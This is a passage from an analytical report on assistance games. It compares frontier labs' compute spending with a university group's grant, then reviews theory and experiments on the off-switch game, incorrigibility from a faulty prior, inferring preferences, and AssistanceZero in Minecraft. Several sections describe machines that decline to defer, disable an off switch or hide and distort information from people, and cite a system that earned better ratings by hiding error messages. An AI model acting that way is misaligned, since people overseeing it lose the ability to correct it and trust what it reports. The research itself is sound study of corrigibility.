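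Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern. When they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they disclosed one-year R&D compute spending of $141 million and $216 million, respectively. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. A university group that obtained a large cluster for one training run would still lack most of the compute a laboratory uses to find out which run is worth doing.

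Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. A second estimate is a little over $8 billion. It assumes that OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025, and that about half of that year's compute went to R&D. If R&D still takes half, it will cost about $25 billion in 2026, but OpenAI has not published the split.

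### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures are better evidence because they come from the company's own accounts. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. The filing carries the standard notice that the commission has not vouched for its accuracy. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the accounts for 2026 are also unaudited.

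In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that free access to the Claude models cost at most another $640 million. Subtracting both leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's internal use of Claude, almost five times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculated this figure as a minimum, but it could overstate spending on research compute because some of the internal use may have little to do with research.

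Anthropic's compute costs rose steeply in the third quarter. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes an outside commentator who put the nine-month compute bill at roughly $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Figures from the filing support this estimate, since compute took 58% of that quarter's $17 billion in revenue, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

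About $5 billion of the quarter's bill was for compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its spending therefore grew faster than its computing power. Comparisons in dollars generally have this weakness, because two groups that pay different prices get different numbers of chips for the same money.

Observer reports that Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045. The total covers two decades of future capacity for every purpose, so it is not comparable to one year of a university's research spending.

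### Which figures to compare with CHAI's grant

CHAI's main grant from 2021 to 2026 averaged $2.39 million a year. The table divides each company figure by that amount.

| Spending | Amount per year | Multiple of CHAI's yearly grant | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 300,000 | Company guidance |
| OpenAI, all compute, 2026 | About $50 billion | 21,000 | Reported commitment |
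| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, 2026 | $11.9 billion (first half doubled) | 5,000 | Press estimate from unaudited accounts |
| OpenAI, R&D compute, 2025 | About $9 billion | 3,800 | Projection |
| OpenAI, final training runs, 2024 | About $0.5 billion | 200 | Estimate based partly on a leak |
| Z.ai, R&D compute, 2024–25 | $216 million | 90 | Listing documents |
| MiniMax, R&D compute, 2024–25 | $141 million | 60 | Listing documents |
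| Alignment teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Unpublished | Unknown | – |

Spending on R&D compute is a much fairer comparison than capital spending because it funds the same kind of activity as the grant. By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend a few thousand times as much as CHAI's main funder gave it. CHAI's grant mainly supports people, while the company figures leave out salaries, so comparing full research budgets would give a higher ratio. But CHAI also has other income. If its budget were twice the grant, the ratio for Anthropic's research compute would fall from 5,000 to 2,500.

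The closest comparison to CHAI would be the laboratories' own alignment teams, which study how to make models act as people intend. The companies do not publish these teams' budgets or their share of the compute. If Anthropic gave alignment research 0.02% of the $11.9 billion, the team's compute budget would match CHAI's grant. A 1% share would give the team $119 million a year in compute, or 50 times the grant.

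### What university researchers can obtain

An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, the middle of the range that Epoch AI used. At that price, CHAI could have rented about 136 H100s all year by spending its whole yearly grant, leaving nothing for students. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s.

Many academic researchers have far fewer than 136 GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at 3 or less out of 5, and only about one in ten had access to H100s. The sample was small, and the share with H100s may well have risen in the two years since.

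The same team measured how long it would take to train existing models on hardware that universities own. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 chips in three days. With more efficient settings, four chips could reproduce it in 18 days, using about a third as many chip-days. Engineering can make up for some of the shortage of chips, but a model of this size is tiny by frontier standards.

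Some universities have bought larger clusters. Princeton, where Fisac works, announced one with 300 H100s in 2024. Researchers across the university share a cluster like this, so a single group would rarely have all of it.

Berkeley gives its professors a free yearly allowance on Savio, the campus computing cluster. Groups that buy machines for the cluster get priority in using them. Berkeley researchers can also apply to the US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It offers time on government and university supercomputers and credits for commercial cloud services.

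Researchers apply to the national programme separately for each project and must describe the work in advance. This suits planned experiments better than the open-ended trial and error that takes up most of a laboratory's research compute. No public record shows how many chip-hours CHAI's researchers get from all these sources combined, so the calculations below use two standard cases instead.

### Training runs in FLOP

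Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. An H100 can in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ of these per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A useful rate of 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40% of the maximum, is realistic for a well-organised run. Eight chips, the number in a standard server, would produce the following total in 30 days:

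8 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ FLOP

A cluster of 300 chips running for a year would produce:

300 × (365 × 86,400 seconds) × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

| Resource | FLOP | Rental cost at $2 per chip-hour | Size of the largest run relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
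| 8 H100s for 30 days | 8 × 10²¹ | $11,500 | 60,000 times |
| 136 H100s for a year (CHAI's whole yearly grant) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million | 290 times |
| 300 H100s for a year | 4 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million | 130 times |
| The largest run with a published estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 1 |

The 300-chip cluster would need about 130 years to complete the largest run. OpenAI's research half, at the same useful rate per chip, could finish it in about 17 days. The assumed 40% is generous to the universities. Denain and Wu used 15 to 35% for pretraining on a similar chip, and at 25% the university totals would be almost 40% lower.

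The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ is more than a year old, and newer models have probably passed it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected the company's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The multiples in the table are therefore more likely too low than too high.

A larger final training run does not always produce a better model. GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, although its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI gained more from post-training. Assistance games are a proposal for how to do post-training, so the size of the largest pretraining run may be the wrong standard for judging whether a university can test them.

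### Starting from an open-weight model

A university can study how to train an assistant without building a language model. Some companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. A research group that starts from a MiniMax or Z.ai model gets the results of a nine-figure research programme for free.

The cost of retraining depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about 2N operations to read or write a token and 6N to learn from it. Consider an experiment in the spirit of an assistance game, with an assistant of 8 billion parameters, a user simulator of the same size, and a third such model as the judge. They go through a million conversations of 4,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. If all three models process every token and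 the assistant then learns from all of them, the total is:

(2N + 2N + 2N + 6N) × 4 × 10⁹ = 12 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because models write text one token at a time. Denain and Wu assumed 5 to 20% of a chip's maximum rate in one part of their analysis and 1 to 10% in another. At 5%, the experiment takes about 2,160 chip-hours and costs $4,300. A server with eight H100s would finish it in 11 days. At 1%, the same server would take eight weeks, and the experiment would cost about $22,000.

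A research project has to pay for failed attempts and comparisons with other methods as well as its main run. Final runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, so a project might reasonably need a budget of ten times the cost of its main run.

| Size of each model | One run | Project at ten times the cost | Share of CHAI's yearly grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | $4,300 | $43,000 | 2% |
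| 70 billion parameters | $38,000 | $380,000 | 16% |

At these prices, CHAI could have afforded several such projects a year with the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues' work on clarifying questions shows that useful experiments are possible with open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The 5,000-to-one ratio in research spending is therefore a misleading guide to what a university can test. If a group at Berkeley has not trained a language model by solving an assistance game, it may lack the engineers, the tasks or a good enough human model, but a shortage of chips would not be a convincing explanation at 8 billion parameters.

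Larger models are harder to train because they need more memory as well as more money. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself and the running totals that guide its updates. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, but eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have a total of 0.64 terabytes.

Some open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. Fully retraining one would take at least 200 H100s just to meet the memory requirements. That is two-thirds of Princeton's cluster, and using that many chips for a month would cost about $290,000. CHAI's yearly grant could have paid for one such month, but not ten. Researchers can save memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small added set, but the chips still have to hold the full model, and this method may change the model's behaviour less.

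Results from open-weight models are only indirect evidence about frontier models. A method that helps an 8-billion-parameter model may be unnecessary for a stronger model that already asks good questions, or may fail because the stronger model finds ways to exploit the judge. A laboratory that wanted direct evidence about its own models would have to run the experiment itself or give outside researchers access to them.

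### What remains closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish the parameters of their leading models. Outsiders can query these models and study the replies, and some companies let customers adjust certain models through an online service. But the company decides which training methods the service offers, and customers cannot examine the model's internal workings or replace its reward with one they designed.

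The laboratories also keep most details of their training pipelines secret, including the order of the stages, the reward models and the practice tasks. University researchers can compare an assistance game with the published version of RLHF, but they cannot tell whether it would improve a laboratory's current method. Any improvement they find might be one the laboratory has already made in another way.

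Some of this knowledge leaks out. Denain and Wu describe ideas spreading through publications and rumours, and companies behind the frontier training on the output of frontier models. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments of their own, so final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. To the extent that knowledge does leak, open-weight models pass some of the frontier laboratories' methods on to universities, but without any record of what those methods were.

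User data may be the hardest thing for a university to replace. OpenAI's products have around one billion users, and its records can show what people ask for, how they correct a wrong answer and when they give up. Researchers need this kind of evidence to build the human model in an assistance game. A university can recruit volunteers or use another language model to simulate the user. Each conversation with a volunteer costs money, and a simulated user may be more patient, consistent or clear about its goal than a real one. More chips would let a university run more simulated conversations, but would not help it check whether the simulator behaves like the people who use a laboratory's products.

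## What the theory proves and which of its problems money could solve

Theorems prove several limits of assistance games, so those limits would remain even if a university had more chips and could run more experiments. Other limits exist because researchers know little about real users, and money can buy some of that knowledge. The main results concern how hard the games are to solve, when a machine should let a person overrule it, what a person's behaviour reveals, and what changes when the two players have different information.

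### The cost of an exact solution

When several players act together and each has private information, every player has to plan for what the others might know. The general form of this problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), and general methods for solving one take time doubly exponential in the problem's size. CIRL games are easier because the goal θ is the only private information. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a single-agent planning problem (a POMDP).

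The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ, the person's goal. At each step, the coordinator picks the machine's action and gives the person an instruction that covers every possible goal, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator's problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair of world state and goal. The machine can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

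The number of possible instructions is the remaining difficulty. With |Aᴴ| human actions, |Θ| goals and |Aᴿ| machine actions, the coordinator has this many choices at every step:

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

Each extra goal multiplies the number of choices by the number of human actions, and the running time of exact POMDP solvers grows exponentially with the number of choices.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to leave the instructions out. A solver plans backwards from the last step, so at any step it already has the machine's planned reply to each human action. Since the person knows θ, the solver can calculate the person's best action for each goal directly instead of trying every instruction. The Bellman update, the equation that computes a plan's value from the value of what follows,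 becomes

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′. Here s includes the goal, α_σ(s) is the value of plan σ in state s, and v(aᴴ) is the plan that the machine follows after seeing aᴴ. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal, although the solver now considers only |Aᴿ| choices per step.

They timed both versions on a cooking game. At each step, the person and the robot can each prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing. Only the person knows the recipe.

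| Possible recipes | Choices per step, standard update | Time, standard update | Time, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Going from two recipes to three made the standard method 89 times slower. OpenAI's research compute was about 6,400 times what CHAI's grant could have rented. Even if each added recipe caused the same slowdown and memory were unlimited, a computer 6,400 times as fast could handle not quite two more recipes. Six researchers achieved more than that with a better equation.

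With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours. But a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, so neither method could compute an exact solution for a chatbot. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe planning over beliefs as too slow to run during an interaction, except in a special class of games.

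Approximate solutions make better use of extra compute, so a large budget is useful once someone has found a good algorithm. Malik and colleagues also put their update into a search method that samples possible futures, and proved that its estimates converge on the right values as the number of samples increases. On a game with four ingredients and four recipes, it averaged 0.63 out of 1 after 30,000 samples, against 0.43 for the standard version, though the results varied widely. Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* also relies on approximation.

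### Guarantees for players who learn

A solver needs to know the game in advance, including the prior over goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, five Berkeley researchers study players who instead learn through repetition. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference θₜ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The paper measures their joint performance by assistance regret:

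regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most over the whole sequence of preferences. Setting α to 1 compares the players with that total, and a smaller α compares them with a fraction of it.

The algorithms achieve vanishing average regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair would have earned 8,000 points over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is about 5,060 points, less a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a new policy, the shortfall grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

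The problem is difficult because there are so many policy pairs. Ten preferences, ten human actions and ten assistant actions give 10²⁰ pairs. The algorithms avoid searching them all by exploiting diminishing returns, as adding another pairing of a signal and a response helps less when the players already have many good ones. Efficient approximation methods exist for problems with this property.

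The paper also proves that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems widely believed to have none. If the person has k actions that serve only as signals, the assistant can give at most k different responses, each of which satisfies some set of preferences. Choosing k responses to satisfy as many preferences as possible is the maximum coverage problem, for which Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e is NP-hard.

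No budget changes this result, but its practical importance is limited because it concerns the worst case. An ordinary task may be much easier, and a method without any guarantee may do better than 63% on it. The assumptions behind the positive result are a more serious limitation:

- The assistant learns its reward after every round. A real assistant would need the user or a judge to supply that number, which brings back the problem of raters who can be fooled.
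- The person follows a learning algorithm as well, and real users will not.
- Running time is polynomial in the number of actions. If each possible sentence counts as an action, that number is astronomical.
- The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Suppose an adversary can choose preferences in response to earlier rounds, with ten preferences and nine signals. The best fixed pair would then satisfy at least 90% of the preferences, but the learners can expect no more than 50%, which breaks the 63% guarantee.

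The paper leaves open how to extend its results to long interactions with a constant goal and to assistants that have private information. These problems need a few theorists with time to work on them, so a modest grant for staff would be more useful than a computing cluster.

### When to let a person decide

The best-known result about assistance games concerns shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that is uncertain whether an action would benefit a person. The machine can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

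Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is the best choice even though the machine considers the action more likely good than bad.

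Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. With a rational person, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

where U is the action's value to the person. In the example, Δ is the smaller of 6 and 4, which matches the difference between 6 and 2. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could be either good or bad. The proof requires the machine to treat the person's decision as evidence about U. If the switch were as random as lightning, deferring would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

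Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is less than the 2 from acting when e exceeds 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A big red off switch would make that journey less safe.

A company can pay for better oversight. Deferring to one reviewer who errs 30% of the time is worth 3. If three such reviewers vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, and the value rises to 3.84. Reviewers with the same training and information often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

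### What happens as the machine learns

One objection is that deference is temporary. An assistant is supposed to learn what people want, and the more it learns, the less it gains from letting them decide. If the machine believes that the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). When p is at least one half, deferring pays only if

e < 1 − p

In other words, the person's error rate has to be lower than the machine's own estimated chance of being wrong.

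| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

As with clarifying questions, the incentive disappears sooner if asking reduces the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results require feedback without such a penalty. If each decision by the person reduces the payoff by 1, the incentive to defer even to a faultless person disappears once p passes 0.9.

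The defence is that a machine with accurate beliefs stops deferring only when its judgement is more reliable than the person's, so people lose nothing when it stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine that knew a person's preferences exactly could lack a fact the person has, and choose something the person knows to be disastrous. An off switch would still be useful in that case.

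Both replies hold only if the machine's confidence is justified. Designers could make a machine artificially uncertain so that it defers more often, but this makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grew with the number of actions available to the machine. They also acknowledged that the machine in their model can learn only from the person's decision. A machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

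### Errors built into the machine

In the calculations above, 0.6 is the machine's own belief. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) separates this belief from the action's true value, which it models as a random draw by "Nature". Nothing in the game makes a badly built machine's belief match the true value.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs small games in which the machine's belief is wrong. In one, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and advises the machine. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 whatever θ is, so the machine ignores the advice. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, and no outcome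 is worth more than 2, so the expected total is negative whatever advice the person gives.

An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty calculation gives continuing a higher value. A hard-coded switch helps because the person can advise the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9.

That protection fails again if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considered rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward led even a correctly programmed machine to shut itself down. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have received worked when avoiding the switch left the machine slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the machine slightly better off.

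Carey's games are consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the machine updates its beliefs correctly from a correct starting point. A machine that allowed for the error would have followed the person's advice. Suppose it assigned a 5% probability to the risky action being disastrous, and expected the person to give wrong advice 0.5% of the time. Advice to take the safe action would raise its probability of disaster from 5% to about 91%, and it would comply.

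But designers would have to anticipate the error, and Carey argues that they cannot anticipate every error. He recommends safety measures that depend on a small component engineers can verify, rather than on a flawless prior and reward function. A company can pay for testing and verification, but no amount of spending would show that a machine's prior covers every mistake its designers might have made.

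### What behaviour can reveal

More observations can correct some wrong beliefs about a person's goals, but not every wrong belief about how those goals lead to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

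When a user rejects a chart of sales by region and asks for one by month, the obvious explanation is that the user wants the monthly chart. But the user might also want the regional chart and always ask for the wrong thing, or have no preference and produce these requests automatically. If an observer has no basis for ruling out such explanations, then for any policy it adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

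Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation, so more records of the same behaviour cannot solve the problem, even for a company with a billion users. Asking the person questions does not solve it either, because an answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume something about how answers relate to goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones, because they are among the simplest. An explanation in which the person has no preferences only has to describe the behaviour, while a realistic one must also separate the person's goals from their biases. This argument is less rigorous than the impossibility proof, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled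 what counts as a reasonable language.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals every day, and often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, and that designers would have to build such assumptions into a machine. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of them. If so, the impossibility result is less of a practical barrier than it appears, but researchers would have to test the quality of the model's inferences by experiment rather than prove it.

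Even a plausible human model can cause failures in a very small task. Lazarski and Fisac consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a person who wants shape A must place the next block at the side, while a person who wants shape B can place it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person works efficiently and ignores the robot, so someone who wants B would choose each position half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, a block at the side raises it to

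2b / (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot builds B whatever the person does, even though the person wants A and has made no mistake. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because both placements are already optimal for B.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person is trying to be understood. Placing the block at the side is ambiguous, so someone who wants B would place it on top. A block at the side therefore indicates A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game when every goal has an action that sets it apart.

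Critics object that a robot of this kind will misread people who are not trying to teach it, and the cooking experiments give this some support. Malik and colleagues found that the robot and a simulated person made the right recipe over 90% of the time when the person acted to teach. The rate fell to about 70% when the person ignored the robot but acted rationally, and to about 40% when that person also made errors. A pilot study gave encouraging signs that real people do teach, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

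Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot they propose responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control even if the model is inaccurate. That is true of the block example, but finding out whether it holds for millions of users would take studies of people working with assistants over long periods. Frontier laboratories are better placed to run those studies.

### When the machine knows more than the person

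The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues removed this assumption and found that a machine can have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether the deletion code is the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

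| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks before running the code, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected value is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an expected value of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Requiring the machine to ask every time therefore lowers the expected value by 0.75.

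If the machine could tell the person which type of code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations, and the value would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine able to report everything it has seen can always leave the decision to the person. But in some games, giving the person more information or adding a limited communication channel makes the machine defer less often under the best policies.

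When a machine and a person have different information, the machine may also limit what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case where hiding information doesn't help. A machine tries to install some software, which works half the time, and can leave error logging off or turn it on. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without the log, the person does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. With it, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so the best policy turns logging on. The paper contrasts this with RLHF, where earlier work showed that a system could earn better ratings by hiding error messages.

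But they also found three reasons for an assistant that shares the person's goals to hide or distort information:

- The assistant may have no other way to communicate. If only the assistant knows which versions of a program will work, it can help by removing the others from the list that the person sees.
- It may want to learn a preference. By misdescribing one of two computers, it can observe a choice that reveals what the person would want later.
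- Less detail may lead to fewer mistakes. Suppose one of two commands is better by either 1 or 7, and a person choosing between them errs more often when the difference is small. Under the standard model of noisy choice that Emmons and colleagues use, a full manual gives an expected value of 3.86. A summary that names the better command without saying by how much gives 3.93.

Unlimited communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, but Emmons and colleagues point out that communication takes effort and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. The third reason remains even if neither player has private information. Neither a theorem nor a larger budget can settle whether an assistant may withhold details because it predicts that the person will handle them badly, since that is a choice about how people should be treated.

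Private information on both sides also makes finding the best pair of policies as hard, in general, as solving a Dec-POMDP. The reduction to a coordinator had made the problem much easier because θ was the only private information.

### What each obstacle calls for

A frontier laboratory's budget would help most with approximate solutions, better oversight and studies of real users. The other obstacles mainly need a new idea or a decision about what to give up.

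| Obstacle | What more compute would do | What more staff or data would do | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solutions become too expensive as goals and actions multiply | Allow slightly larger exact solutions and much better approximate ones | Produce better algorithms | New algorithms, then compute |
| No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best result in every game | Nothing | Identify easier classes of game | Methods that work well without a worst-case guarantee |
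| Learning guarantees assume visible rewards, a cooperative algorithm for the person and preferences that do not react | Nothing | Allow theorists to weaken the assumptions | New theory |
| People make mistakes when overseeing a machine | Run tools that check the machine's work | Lower the error rate | Money for reviewers and tools |
| A confident machine gains little by deferring | Little by itself | Test whether the confidence is justified | Accurate estimates of uncertainty |
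| The reward function or prior contains an error | Allow more testing | Find some errors and verify small components | A shutdown mechanism that does not depend on the prior |
| Behaviour alone does not determine goals | Nothing | Nothing, if the data are only more of the same behaviour | Explicit assumptions about people |
| Human models may not fit real users | Train more detailed models | Show how people actually teach and correct assistants | User data and long studies |
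| The machine has information that the person lacks | Little by itself | Improve how machines explain what they know | Better communication, or acceptance of lower rewards in exchange for control |

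## Experiments that train assistants by solving assistance games

Exact methods for solving assistance games fail when there are more than a handful of possible goals, and approximate methods still need a model of the person that fits real behaviour. Most earlier experiments avoided both problems by using small, artificial tasks, such as collecting gemstones on a grid, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and tested it with real players.

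### The building game

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That gives over 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any one moment. The person sees the target house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks and what the person does, but not the blueprint.

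The hidden parameter θ is the target house. Both players earn 1 when either places a correct block or removes a wrong one, and lose 1 when either makes a mistake. The target houses came from an existing collection that people had built in Minecraft, and the researchers held some back for testing. Guessing the target is easier than one would expect from the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰, because houses have floors, walls and roofs. An assistant that sees someone outline a rectangle can start digging the foundation without knowing anything about the windows.

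Laidlaw and colleagues also designed the task so that university groups could afford to work on it. Minecraft is slow, so they wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast.

### Why standard reinforcement learning learned to do nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly based on the rewards it receives. They tested each assistant in 1,000 games with a simulated person and with houses that did not appear in training.

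| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO fails because of how the assistant is rewarded. An assistant that is right about a block with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 1, so building has a positive expected reward only when p is above one half. At the start of training its guesses are nearly always wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building. The shared reward also depends on the person's actions, which makes the effect of the assistant's own actions harder to detect.

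The best PPO variant replaced the shared reward with one that counted only the assistant's own blocks, and its training also encouraged choosing the right type of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can build instead.

### Predicting the goal and searching for an action

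AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by simulating possible moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will earn a reward, so a neural network has to predict both. The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

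- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward to expect from here on
- how likely each block type is at each location in the finished house
- how likely each possible action is to be the person's next one

The third output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ goals manageable. The network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, instead of listing houses. That is enough to calculate an action's expected reward, because placing or breaking a block changes only one location. If the network gives a location an 80% chance of being stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

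To choose an action, the program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Within the tree, it picks the assistant's action a with the highest score:

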